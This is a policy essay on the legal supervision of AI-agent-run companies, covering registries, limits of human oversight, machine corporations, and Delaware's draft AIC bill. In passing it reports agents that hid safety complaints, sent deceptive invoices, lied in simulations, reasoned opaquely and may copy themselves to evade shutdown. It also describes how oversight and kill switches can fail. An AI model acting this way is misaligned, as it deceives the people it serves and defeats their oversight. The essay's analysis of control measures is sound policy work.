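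Thin identity works much better when companies cost little to form. If officials have verified the owner of each of the 1,000 A-corps, a search for that person's name should find them all. A court could then consider treating them as one business. This works only if people can search the registry by owner as well as by company, and if the registry lists the human who ultimately owns each company, even when there are parent companies in between. Both are ordinary administrative tasks that don't require a theory of what AIs want.

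### Registering the agents instead

Another approach is to register agents directly. Wharton professor Kevin Werbach proposes a three-tier registry of agents in *Agents, Inc.*, and Hoel and Aguirre also want a registry. An agent could keep the same registration as it moved from one company to the next. If one agent ran a thousand LLCs, a good registry would link them even if they had different owners on paper. Under the A-corp scheme, by contrast, an agent has no legal identity of its own, and outsiders deal only with the company.

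It is hard to decide what to register. Registering every copy separately would have required seventeen entries for about twenty minutes' work by the copies of Claude in the home-network example, but a single entry for all of them would not show which copy approved the route. The A-corp approach avoids this problem by registering a company and letting the number of agents inside it vary.

Dividing a registry into tiers can at least keep the burden proportionate, because an agent that compares taxi prices does not need the same checks as one that moves money. *How to Count AIs* suggests a similar approach, a lighter version of its rules that would apply only in fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

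A government could also combine the two approaches by registering the person or firm that operates a group of agents and requiring that operator to issue a signed token to each copy of an agent. Investigators could then trace an act to a human, as they could with an A-corp. The operator would not need to form a new company, so registration would not give the agents' owner another layer of limited liability.

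## How people can supervise an agent-run company, and stop it

A register that links the charger shop to its owner lets a victim find out whom to sue, but it doesn't prevent the sale of more bad chargers. To prevent that, someone has to notice what the agents are doing and be able to stop them. "Human oversight" can mean approving decisions before they take effect, checking them afterwards, or halting the company. An owner may be able to do one of these but not the others. Andon Labs could presumably close Andon Market at any time, but for months it didn't notice that Luna had lost track of its own attendance policy.

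### How far one person's attention goes

Suppose an agent-run shop makes 200 decisions a day, including orders, prices, refunds and replies to customers, and a person needs one minute to review each. That person could review 480 decisions in an eight-hour day, enough to cover two companies. If one person is responsible for 1,000 companies, the agents make 200,000 decisions a day and the person can review 0.24 percent of them. Reviewing every decision would take 417 full-time reviewers, whose wages would probably exceed what the agents saved.

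Someone with 1,000 companies can approve only about one decision from each company every two days, so prior approval has to be selective. A rule could send that person only the important items, such as payments over $500 and any message that mentions heat, fire or injury. The shop's three complaints would have taken three minutes to read. But if the agent decides what counts as a safety complaint, it won't pass on an overheating complaint that it has marked as resolved. A crude keyword filter outside the agent's control would be safer.

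Checking a random sample of decisions afterwards is a good way to find a bad instruction that every agent follows, but it would probably miss a single charger shop. If the same fault affects one decision at each of the 1,000 companies in a day, a sample of 480 has about a 91 percent chance of including at least one example. If the agents make only one disastrous decision that day, the chance of including it is 0.24 percent.

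Software can also apply limits that people set in advance. Blycha and colleagues propose registering each agent to an identified legal person and checking each act against written terms as the agent performs it. This would work well for a spending cap, which software can apply 200,000 times a day. It is much harder to write a term that defines when three complaints about a warm charger amount to a danger.

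### Why more agents may not mean more care

An operator short of human reviewers could ask agents to check each other. Many agent-run companies will have several agents anyway, as Andon Labs' Stockholm café does. However, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents often took less care than a single agent running on the same model.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 percent of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, so no program could meet both goals and the agents had to choose. A single agent did the whole job in some runs, while in others a manager agent divided it into eight parts and gave each to a different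 programming agent.

The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than those of single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Claude Opus 4.7, and only about one with the less capable Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A model's capability therefore doesn't predict how safely it will behave in a team.

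To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished sepsis program on patient records, and so less likely to discover that it missed cases. When they did, they were less likely to fix it, often because the fault lay outside their own part of the job. Adjusting for these behaviours shrank the average gap across models from 24 points to four. The pattern resembles what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which each bystander at an accident leaves it to the others to help. Diffusion of responsibility explained the results of the news task less well.

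Group chats and extra reviewers did not reliably close the gap. The most effective remedy was to write down the safety requirements and appoint a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program and free to change any part of it. In the charger shop, a safety lead could have read the complaints and cancelled the next stock order. This precaution takes few resources and seems well worth taking, although the study covered only Claude models.

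A safety lead would be less useful if an operator put the complaints agent in one company and the stock agent in another, because it could not cancel the order without authority over both companies. The study didn't test this arrangement, but splitting a business into separate companies could plausibly divide responsibility even further. A safety lead is also software, so a court can't hold it responsible if it fails.

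### The case against machine corporations

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that some companies will be nearly impossible to hold accountable. They use the term M-corp (machine corporation) for a company run by AI in which no identifiable person has both real control over the company and legal responsibility for what it does. Erik Hoel works at Bicameral Labs, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that opposes legal personhood for AI.

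Part of their concern is about power. Over several centuries, companies have gained many of the rights of persons. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, points out that an AI running a company would in effect inherit those rights, including the right to spend money on influencing elections. The rest of the argument is about enforcement, which bears more directly on companies that cost little to set up.

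If an M-corp breaks the law, there is nobody to imprison. The worst penalties are a fine and dissolution, so an M-corp can treat the fine as a business cost. If selling unsafe chargers earns $20,000 and carries a one in ten chance of a $100,000 fine, the expected fine is $10,000, so breaking the law is profitable. If the company has only $3,000 to pay with, the expected fine falls to $300. A human manager would make the same calculation but would also have to consider prison. Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre conclude that M-corps look "tailor-made for anti-social work and skullduggery."

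The missing threat of prison is a real weakness, but it may make less difference than has been claimed. Most human managers whose companies break safety rules are unlikely to go to prison. An agent may also behave well for reasons other than fear of punishment. GPT-6 Astra never lied in Andon Labs' vending simulation, but other models did, so a regulator can't assume that an agent has been trained well.

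Evidence is another difficulty, because some developers are training models to reason in formats that people find harder to read, known as neuralese. A prosecutor might then be able to show that the agent refunded three customers and carried on selling, but not why it did so. The vast size of an M-corp's reasoning logs is less of a problem now that prosecutors can search them with AI.

Hoel and Aguirre's most worrying scenario involves thousands of M-corps that register in one jurisdiction and trade in others. When regulators act against one company, the group challenges the regulators in court, moves that company's assets to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one actor runs many fake identities, except that here each identity is a real company that can sue. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes a simpler version, where a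 corporation creates another to do something illegal and then cease to exist, so that the first escapes responsibility.

Cheap formation makes this scenario much more plausible. Meow advertises that it can form a company in fifteen minutes. At that rate, one agent could form 2,880 companies in the thirty days that Delaware gives a company to replace its registered agent. A regulator who closed them one at a time could not keep up. However, starting again as a new company would be much harder for a business that depends on its reputation and credit than for one that only sends false invoices.

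### What Hoel and Aguirre would require

Hoel and Aguirre's main remedy is to require every company formed or operating in a jurisdiction to have at least one accountable human. Covering companies that only trade there is important because an operator could otherwise register elsewhere and ignore the rule. Hoel and Aguirre say they haven't worked out how far one jurisdiction can restrict companies formed in another.

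They would add a national registry that gives each agent an ID, like a car's licence plate, and ties it to a human supervisor. They would also ban AI reasoning that people can't read and make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability for harm. Finally, they suggest that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, could update those standards to cut M-corps off from banks.

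The banking rule looks the easiest to enforce, because banks already check who owns their customers and a company without an account can't easily collect money from ordinary buyers. It would do little about an M-corp that used only cryptocurrency. Being able to read an agent's reasoning would also help. Bottleneck Labs could tell from its Qwen agent's written reasoning that it had sent the uninvited invoices deliberately. But written reasoning is useful only if it contains the agent's real reasons and somebody keeps a copy.

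### A person who lends a name to 10,000 companies

Hoel and Aguirre also admit they don't know how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. If an operator pays someone $20 a year for each of 10,000 companies, that person earns $200,000 a year. Working 230 days a year, they would have about 11 minutes a year for each company, enough to review 11 of its 73,000 decisions at one minute each.

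Nominee directors already do much the same job for human clients, and LoPucki's examples of people with more than 4,000 directorships show that the practice can reach this scale. British directors must exercise independent judgment and reasonable care, and they cannot contract out of either duty. The law can also impose duties on a shadow director, someone whose instructions the board is used to following. But directors owe these duties to the company, so if the operator controls the company, the person who wanted an obedient director also decides whether the company sues. A liquidator might sue after the company fails, if there is enough money left to pay for the case.

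Making the accountable human personally liable would discourage some people from taking the job. If each company had a 0.1 percent chance a year of causing $500,000 of harm, someone accountable for 10,000 companies could expect to be liable for about ten accidents and $5 million of harm a year. Nobody with a house to lose should accept that risk for $200,000 in pay. Someone with no savings might accept it, but then neither the company nor the person could compensate the victims. The accountable human therefore needs insurance or substantial assets.

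Prison can deter a person with no money, but most serious crimes require a guilty mind, and a nominee could honestly say they knew nothing about the chargers. A legislature could solve this by making it an offence to take the post without access to the agents' logs, the power to change their instructions and a working way to stop payments. A prosecutor would then only have to prove that the nominee lacked these powers.

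A nominee with 10,000 companies might satisfy even this rule, because one master switch could stop them all. But the nominee would have little idea when to use it. The law would also have to require some minimum work, such as reading every safety complaint within a day. If each company received six safety complaints a year, the nominee could read them all in about four hours and twenty minutes each working day. So the number of companies doesn't by itself show that supervision is a sham, though the nominee would still know very little about any one company.

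### Limiting the number of companies per person

A legislature could also cap the number of companies for which one person can be the accountable human. With a cap of 20, an operator with 10,000 companies would need 500 people. If each person charged $2,000 a year, the cap would add $100 to the yearly cost of every company, restoring part of the cost that cheap formation had removed. Supervision would still be incomplete, because a person with 20 companies could review only 12 percent of their decisions.

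A strict cap would also affect honest businesses, such as a property developer who keeps each building in a separate LLC. The cap would probably work better as a threshold above which the accountable human needs a licence, insurance and occasional inspections. There is some precedent for such licensing in the Cayman Islands, which has registered and licensed the directors of regulated investment funds since 2014.

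Regulators could also ban people who do the job badly. In South Africa, a court can declare a director delinquent and bar them from directorships for at least seven years. A similar ban would ruin the business of a nominee who serves 10,000 companies, because all of them would need a new accountable human at once. But regulators might hesitate to ban the nominee if many of those companies had honest customers and staff.

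### A holding company that humans control

Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, doubts that naming a responsible human is enough when no human meaningfully took part in the decision. Brensing would instead build supervision into the company's ownership. Humans would control a holding company that owns operating companies run by AI. Each operating company would have a limited purpose and have to be open about its operations, and the humans could reverse the arrangement. A pilot using EU limited companies is in development.

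If the charger shop worked this way, the holding company would be its sole member and could change the operating agreement, replace the agent or stop sales without going to court. A paid nominee might have the same legal powers but would be reluctant to use them against the person paying. Whoever controls the holding company would not have that conflict, unless they were a nominee too.

This structure looks almost the same as the one Meow recommends, but Meow recommends it partly to contain lawsuits, while Brensing wants the holding company to provide "ultimate human liability". A public register might not show the difference. A parent company doesn't ordinarily have to pay its subsidiary's debts, so Brensing's design would protect victims only if the holding company had to guarantee those debts and had the money or insurance to pay them.

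A holding company also doesn't give its managers more time to supervise. A manager responsible for 10,000 subsidiaries still has 480 minutes in an eight-hour day, so the structure is more useful for stopping a subsidiary than for noticing that it needs to be stopped.

### Stopping the money, the company and the agent

An agent-run company is harder to stop than it looks, because the money, the legal entity and the agent are separate. Each measure leaves something running:

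| Measure | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing accounts | Payments out of those accounts | Cryptocurrency payments, and business through other companies |
| Suspending the company | New business in the company's name, for a time | The agent and sister companies |
| Dissolving the company | The company, once it has settled its affairs | The agent and sister companies |
| Revoking the agent's registration | Business with anyone who checks the registry | Business with anyone who doesn't |
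| Switching off the agent | That copy of the agent | Other copies |

The first step in stopping a company should usually be to freeze its accounts. An agent can move money in seconds, so a court may have to order the freeze before the company hears about it. The order should also cover every company under the same control, or the agent could use a sister company's account. Identifying those companies requires ownership information that American states don't collect. A well-drafted freeze would still let the company pay wages and refunds, so that staff and customers don't suffer for the operator's conduct.

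Suspension gives a regulator time to investigate without destroying a business that may turn out to be innocent. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* similarly argues that even if the law recognised some future AI as a natural person, officials could justify a reversible suspension that saved its weights and state (what it had learned and what it was doing) much more easily than permanent deletion. The argument is stronger for companies, which exist only because a state allows them to. A regulator could reasonably suspend a company for two weeks on fairly modest evidence, as long as dissolving the company required much better evidence. Delaware's draft bill also includes suspension powers.

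The owner of a disposable company may welcome its dissolution, even though it sounds like the most severe penalty. If the company closes quickly, a victim who hasn't yet sued may find no money and nobody to answer the claim. A regulator should therefore preserve the agent's logs and instructions, identify the owner and secure any remaining assets before dissolving the company.

Dealing with the agent is a separate task. Blycha and colleagues call revoking an agent's legal authority a "legal kill switch". The program might keep running, but a supplier that checked the registry would refuse its orders. Switching off the program itself is simple if a cooperative firm hosts it, and harder if the operator has copies elsewhere. Blycha and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report from October 2026, which found that models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. If that is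 right, regulators will sometimes have to cut off an agent's money and contracts without being sure they have stopped the agent.

### Slowing down formation

Registries could make agent-run companies easier to supervise and stop by limiting how many companies each beneficial owner can form a month. With a limit of five, forming 1,000 would take nearly 17 years. This would not hinder first-time founders, but it would let a regulator close an operator's companies faster than the operator could replace them.

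The limit would have to apply to the verified human owner, because a limit on whoever files the papers would block formation firms that file for thousands of unrelated customers. It would also have to count companies that a person owns through other companies. The UK already has some of the information needed, but Delaware and Wyoming would first have to start collecting it.

A registry could charge a rising fee instead of setting a fixed monthly limit. Suppose the first company is free, the second costs $1, the third $2, and so on. An operator would pay $499,500 to form 1,000 companies but only $780 to form forty. In the earlier example, an operator whose agents do 1,000 risky jobs a year cut its expected payouts by about $423,000 by splitting into forty companies, so a $780 fee would not discourage it. The monthly limit wouldn't prevent the split either, since forming forty companies would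 take only eight months. Both measures are better at preventing sudden surges in new companies than at ensuring that victims are compensated, which still requires insurance or an owner who can pay.

Neither measure would affect Delaware's unfiled series unless Delaware required a filing for each series. An operator could also form five companies a month in each of several states. A state that imposed a limit alone would lose fees to states that didn't.

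## The Delaware and Argentine bills, and competition between jurisdictions

Companies supply about a third of Delaware's revenue, and state officials hope agent-run companies will add to it. A draft bill there would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, with an AI agent as its legal manager. An Argentine bill would let a company exist without human shareholders. China is more cautious and encourages people to run one-person companies with AI's help. Each government can set rules for its own companies, but those companies may also trade in places that never agreed to the rules.

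### Where Delaware's bill stands

No legislator has introduced the AIC bill. The text, dated 2 June 2026, looks like a finished bill for the Delaware General Assembly, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), but the space for sponsors is blank. State Representative Cyndie Romer, who sits on the subcommittee that worked on it, told the news outlet Spotlight Delaware that the legislature would not consider it until next year. Quinn reported on 19 November that it was still a draft. It would need three-fifths of the votes in each house because it imposes a tax.

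Some announcements made the plan sound further along than it was. In July 2025 the Delaware Department of State published *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (Delaware Department of State, 2025), but the legislature had only passed a joint resolution in favour of a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a state relaxes some of its rules. The announcement included the caveat that the sandbox "requires actual legislation to become reality". At the end of that year a subcommittee was still turning ideas into a possible bill, according to the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025). In April 2026 the billionaire Mark Cuban posted that a US state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin, a digital currency pegged to ordinary money. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox plan.

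### How an AIC would work

If the owner of the charger shop wanted to turn it into an AIC, the owner's holding company would have to apply, because the sandbox accepts only entities organised under Delaware law. The application would go to a committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice. The application would describe the risks to the public, explain how the trial would end and list the Delaware rules from which the company wanted an exemption. The company would also have to swear that it could shut the agent down. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide, and an agency that enforces a rule could veto any exemption from it.

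After approval, the holding company would form the AIC and become its only member. The public certificate would name the member, state the company's purpose and disclose that an AI agent runs the business. An ordinary Delaware LLC's certificate includes none of this. But in the sandbox the member is always another entity, so a victim might still have to find out who owns the holding company.

The AIC could have any lawful purpose except banking. When Spotlight Delaware asked about a small nuclear power plant, the bill's main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz of the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, doubted that a real company would try it. The committee could refuse such an application, but the bill's text does not exclude such a plant.

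An AIC would have to keep an AI agent as its manager. An owner who removed the agent could run the business for up to 30 days while choosing another. After that, a court could dissolve the AIC for having no AI manager. This is an odd rule for a trial of whether AI management works, since handing the business back to people would often be the sensible response to a failure.

The manager would have to document every action in a signed record, and the member could read any of the company's records. The holding company would have to keep records for two years after the trial, including all of the agent's inputs and outputs, so the charger shop's three complaints would still be on record when someone investigated the fire.

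The draft also makes it easier to prove what the company knew. It presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended the consequences an ordinarily prudent person would foresee. These presumptions, like Mukherjee and Chang's principle about training data, could make almost any accident count as foreseeable. They are easier to defend than that principle because they count against the company rather than against a human who never saw the data. But a victim may have an easy case against a company that can't pay.

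The biggest restriction is that an AIC in the sandbox may test its business only with a "counterparty", which must be an entity. The bill's definition of an entity excludes individuals, so the charger shop could sell to a hotel or a retailer but not to a householder, and Andon Market could not operate in its present form. Before dealing with a counterparty, the AIC would have to disclose its member, its registration number, its liability protection and the date the trial ends. It would also have to explain that Delaware does not endorse the business and that disputes must go to the state's Court of Chancery. Because only counterparties must receive these warnings, a hotel guest whose room caught fire would not have been given them.

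### When the member has to pay

An AIC, like an LLC, is responsible for its own debts. The draft also gives an AIC's member a protection that LLC owners lack. Because the law treats an AI agent as its user's tool, someone harmed by an ordinary LLC might argue that the owner was the real user, or that the company itself was the owner's tool. An AIC's member could defeat both arguments if the AIC was "adequately capitalized" when the act occurred.

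To meet that standard, the AIC must be able to pay its debts as they fall due and have enough capital for its business. Its assets must exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, by a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or very safe short-term securities. The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. If the minimum were $3,000, it would cover very little of the victim's loss in a $200,000 fire.

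The member's protection fails or weakens in these situations:

- **The AIC had too little capital when it acted.** The victim can then argue that it was the member's instrument or agent, but still has to prove it.
- **The member used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law.** The draft defines "willful" to include cases where the person should have known that the law prohibited such conduct, so carelessness can be enough.
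- **The member caused or allowed business outside the stated purpose.** This also applies if the member should have known. Selling electric heaters might count if the certificate mentioned only phone accessories.
- **The member knowingly took out money that the AIC needed to stay adequately capitalised.** The member must then return the excess.
- **The member did something that makes it liable under other law.** An order to keep selling dangerous chargers could qualify.

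An owner who never opened the inbox would probably escape all of these if the company was properly funded, because selling chargers was within its purpose and the owner did not use it to break the law. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the proposed protection too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

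However, another part of the draft could make the member pay for nearly everything. The member must keep adding money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and the AIC's creditors can enforce this duty. Suppose the minimum is $50,000 and the AIC has $60,000 in cash and no debts. If it becomes liable for a $200,000 fire, it would need assets of more than $250,000 to be adequately capitalised again. Read literally, the draft requires the member to add more than $190,000 and lets the victim demand the payment.

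That reading conflicts with the rule that the member is not liable for the AIC's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". It also seems to conflict with the intent of the drafter, Zeberkiewicz, who told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive to join the sandbox was the chance to test an autonomous company with a liability shield. A judge might therefore limit the duty to shortfalls that existed before the accident. The victim would then collect about $60,000 instead of $200,000, so legislators should settle the meaning before passing a bill.

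If they chose the literal reading, splitting a business into many AICs would save its owner nothing, because the member would have to make up the shortfall in each. But the member is itself a company, and although it must prove that it is well funded when it applies, the draft does not require it to stay that way. A holding company that paid out its money during the trial could leave the victim with a valid claim and nobody able to pay it.

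Forming many companies as AICs would also be expensive. Each would owe $1,000 a year in tax, more than twice what an LLC pays, and the state would collect this tax ahead of other creditors if the AIC became insolvent. Each innovation would need its own application. An AIC could not be a member of another AIC, though the draft would not stop it from owning an LLC that became a member. Anyone who wanted a thousand disposable companies would do better to form ordinary LLCs and have an agent manage them in practice.

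### Who would supervise the trial, and who could see the results

Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, would chair the committee, appoint two of its members, set the minimum capital and administer the sandbox unless somebody else was designated. The administrator would need only "reasonable grounds" to believe that a participant had broken the law or was about to, either to suspend the participant or to order an AIC dissolved. The participant could appeal only to the committee. The Attorney General or a creditor could also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that was underfunded or acting unlawfully.

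Patibanda-Sanchez has also promoted the plan with a company that has an interest in it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, presented it in Fortune in July. John Nay is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, a legal AI company. Norm Ai republished the article on its website and described the project as a "partnership with the state of Delaware", and PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* reported that Norm Ai was leading it. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* pointed out that the plan's public authors have a conflict of interest, since one is the official who would run it and the other founded the firm building it. A state may well need technical help to write such a law, but Norm Ai could later sell services to AICs, and nothing in the draft would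 stop a Delaware company it owned from applying to run one.

The state also has a financial motive. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission in June that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", and hopes to write the AIC into permanent law if the trial goes well.

Outsiders would have trouble judging whether it had. Under the draft, Delaware's public-records law would not cover records that participants submit to the committee or administrator. The committee could share them with other regulators, prosecutors with a grand jury subpoena and the state auditor, but a journalist could not demand them. A victim who sued could presumably still seek the company's own copies. Applicants have a reasonable interest in protecting trade secrets, but that hardly justifies withholding the number of safety complaints an AIC received.

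The committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last trial's end. The sandbox could begin operating up to six months after the bill became law and would last 30 months, while the whole Act would expire 36 months after becoming law. If the last trial ended near the Act's expiry, the duty to report on it could lapse before the report was due. The draft also leaves open what would happen to an AIC with unpaid claims once the Act had expired.

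The secrecy and the liability shield attracted attention in Congress. On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer asking for documents, including details of safety assessments and industry involvement. In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, Comer complained of a "Lack of Transparency". According to TechSpot, Comer warned that the investigation could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives, and Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

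Comer may not be able to pursue it. *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* (Sprunt, 2026) names Robert Garcia as the committee's incoming chair. Garcia, a Democrat like Meyer, has begun by preparing investigations of President Trump's allies. The committee could still take an interest in Delaware, but the letter by itself does not stop the state from introducing the bill.

### Argentina's bill and China's one-person companies

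Argentina's bill, which President Javier Milei has promoted, would make human shareholders optional, so a founder there would not need Bayern's zero-member LLC or two companies that own each other. The company would still need a human legal representative, and the promoter, who sets the company up, would have unlimited liability at formation.

How far the promoter's liability protects the customer depends on how long it lasts. The charger fire happened after the shop had been trading for a while, so the customer gains nothing if the promoter answers only for debts that arise while the company is being set up. Liability that continued after registration would protect the customer better than anything in ordinary LLC law. The human representative is a weaker safeguard, because a paid nominee could fill the post.

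China has encouraged one-person companies in which a founder uses AI to do work that once needed staff. The founder remains the shareholder, so these businesses are closer to a person using AI than to a company that AI owns or controls.

China's Company Law is unusually strict with sole shareholders, who are jointly liable for the company's debts unless they can prove that its property is separate from their own. In an American veil-piercing case, the victim generally has to prove that the owner mixed the two. The Chinese rule helps victims when the owner is disorganised, but it would help less if an agent kept the accounts tidy.

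China also used to have limits that could slow mass formation. One person could own only one single-shareholder limited company, and that company could not set up another. A revision that took effect in July 2024 dropped both restrictions, which helped ordinary entrepreneurs but also removed a simple obstacle to one person owning a large number of these companies.

| | Delaware's draft AIC | Argentina's bill | China's AI-assisted one-person company |
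|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | One member, which must be a Delaware entity during the trial | Shareholders, who need not be human | One human shareholder |
| Who manages it | An AI agent | AI, with a human legal representative | The owner, with AI's help |
| Who pays for harm | The AIC, and sometimes its member | The company, with the promoter fully liable at formation | The company, and the owner too unless they can prove its property is separate |
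| Who can stop it | The member, the sandbox's administrator and committee, or the Court of Chancery | The courts, and any shareholders it has | The owner, regulators or the courts |

### Why a company's home law travels with it

A company formed in Delaware can trade in California without adopting California's rules on how to organise itself. Under the internal affairs rule, the law of the place that chartered a company governs matters such as who may manage it, how its owners vote and what duties its managers owe them. Without the rule, a company that traded in fifty states could face fifty different sets of requirements for choosing its board. The rule also lets founders choose their company law without moving any of their business.

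This makes charter competition possible. Governments offer favourable law to attract registrations, and they earn fees from companies that may do nothing else there. New Jersey led this business until 1913, when it tightened its law under Governor Woodrow Wilson. Many companies moved their charters to Delaware, and New Jersey did not win them back when it repealed the changes a few years later. The competition now extends to AI. In the Delaware News announcement of the 2025 resolution, state senator Stephanie Hansen praised the sandbox for "putting Delaware ahead of other states".

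LoPucki argues that this competition makes it "virtually impossible" for any government to regulate algorithmic control of companies. If one state banned it, an operator could form the company elsewhere or move an existing company's charter with a few filings. Some government would probably accept the company for the fees. Even a government that wanted to enforce a ban might not notice software was in control, because it doesn't know who controls the companies it charters.

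Europe's experience supports part of this argument. In the *Centros* case, a Danish couple formed a British company to avoid Denmark's minimum capital rule, though the company did no business in Britain. In 1999 the European Court of Justice held that Denmark had to register the company's Danish branch. Many German founders also chose British companies, and in 2008 Germany introduced a company form with a minimum capital of one euro. One country's permissive company law had undermined a rule meant to protect creditors in other countries. However, the decision depended on EU law, so it would not by itself oblige Denmark to accept a company from Delaware or Argentina.

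A company formed under Delaware's draft would cost more than an LLC, need capital and have to go before a committee, so the draft doesn't fit the simplest version of a race to the bottom. Delaware seems to be competing for established firms that want legal certainty, and such firms have reasons to avoid a charter with a bad reputation. The race LoPucki fears is more likely among jurisdictions with no other corporate business to protect. That race may not require a new law, because LLC statutes already have few requirements about who makes a company's decisions.

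LoPucki is on strong ground about who runs a company, but host governments keep a good deal of power over what it does.

A state can require anyone who sells medicines, moves money or drives passengers to have a licence, wherever their company was formed. It can also require insurance or a named human supervisor as a condition of the licence, provided it treats local companies the same way. American states also require outside companies that regularly do local business to register, and can generally bar those that don't from suing in their courts. The model LLC act that many states follow forbids them from refusing registration merely because an LLC's home law is different. An AIC is not called an LLC, so it is unclear whether that protection would cover it. A state such as Utah, which bans the recognition of AI personhood, might object to a statute that counts an AI manager as a person.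 Licensing does little to control a charger shop, though, because selling chargers rarely requires a licence.

A host country can order its banks to refuse companies whose owners they cannot identify. An AIC could not easily avoid banks, because it must hold its minimum capital in cash, bank deposits or safe securities. A stablecoin balance apparently would not count, despite Cuban's suggestion. An Argentine company that dealt only in cryptocurrency would be harder to reach until it had to pay a supplier who wanted ordinary money.

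**Tax.** The US Supreme Court held in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018) that states can require sellers with no local premises to collect sales tax. South Dakota's law applied to sellers with more than $100,000 of sales in the state. An operator with 1,000 companies could sell nearly $100 million of goods there while keeping each company below the threshold, unless the state combined the sales of companies under the same control. Online marketplaces reduce this problem by collecting the tax themselves.

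In tort cases, courts usually apply the law of the place where the injury happened, or of the place most closely connected with it. The draft allows for this by applying Delaware law to an AIC's torts "unless principles governing choice of law require otherwise". If a charger sold by an AIC started a fire in Sacramento, California law would probably decide whether the AIC was liable, and AB 316 would stop the AIC from blaming the agent's autonomy.

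Tort law is much weaker against the owner. The company's home law usually determines whether a member must pay the company's debts, and many states' LLC statutes expressly provide for this. California could therefore hold the AIC liable for $200,000 while Delaware law protected the member who had put $60,000 into it. This gap is serious because host countries most need to hold the owner liable when the company has no money.

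A host state could get around it by regulating the operator's conduct instead of the owner's status. It could require anyone who runs a sales agent in the state to have a human read safety complaints, and make the operator liable for failing to do so. The Supreme Court drew the same distinction in *Bestfoods*, holding that a parent company is not liable for its subsidiary's pollution merely because it owns the subsidiary, but can be liable for running the polluting plant itself. Collecting from an operator abroad would still be difficult.

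Congress could go further than any state and override the internal affairs rule within the United States. It did so in 2002, when it required companies listed on American stock exchanges to have audit committees of independent directors, whatever their home state's law allowed. A federal law could require every company that trades across state lines to have an accountable human, so Delaware could not attract companies with a more permissive rule. No equivalent body could impose this requirement on both Delaware and Argentina.

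Large markets also have bargaining power. The draft would let Delaware's committee make agreements with other states and foreign regulators so that sandbox participants could operate there. California or France could refuse unless each AIC carried insurance for the harm it might do locally. A firm that wanted to sell chargers to hotels in Lyon would have good reason to accept that condition, but an operator planning to email false invoices for a week and then abandon the company would have no reason to ask for permission.

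## The case for and against a legal form for AI-run companies

An operator can already have an agent run an ordinary LLC. Anyone arguing for or against a special legal form therefore has to explain what benefits or harms it would have that an LLC doesn't.

### Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's argument

In their Fortune article on the Delaware plan, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that agents will do business whether or not the law allows it, that a ban would drive them abroad or into anonymity, and that a legal form would give victims a company to sue. They also imply that limited liability would attract operators, since they stress that the AIC's liability shield protects only sandbox participants that follow the rules.

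Agents are already trading, so the first claim is hard to dispute, but it may not show that they need a new legal form. Chesterman points out that software can take part in commerce without being a legal person, because the law already binds its user. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez could reply that this works only if there is a user to bind. Nay argued in *Science* in 2023 that nothing in several states' law clearly prevents an AI from operating a company with no human in charge. If so, the law needs a rule for companies with no one to bind. But an AIC in the sandbox always has a member, so the ordinary rule could have bound that member if the draft didn't limit the rule.

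Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez think a ban would fail because the activity would move "offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure beyond the reach of any court". But a ban can be useful even if some people evade it, as laws against money laundering are. Someone who sells chargers to Californians needs payment processing, warehousing and advertising, and the businesses that provide these mostly obey American courts. The operators most likely to go offshore also seem least likely to apply for a scheme that requires signed logs and a named member.

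A lawful route could still make a ban easier to enforce. A bank that can deal with registered companies has less reason to risk dealing with unregistered ones. But *How to Count AIs* warns that many businesses would rather not check the companies they deal with, because checking costs money and it is harder to blame someone who never knew. A legal form therefore seems to need a ban alongside it. The ban would be even more important if formation were nearly free, because an anonymous company would cost almost nothing while an AIC would owe Delaware $1,000 a year.

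The claim that a legal identity helps victims is weaker. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say it creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". But victims can usually sue someone already, and the new legal entity may have less money than that person. If the owner of the charger shop had traded without a company, the customer could have sued the owner and perhaps had the owner's house sold to pay the damages. Chesterman worries that new legal persons would let people "hide behind synthetic fronts".

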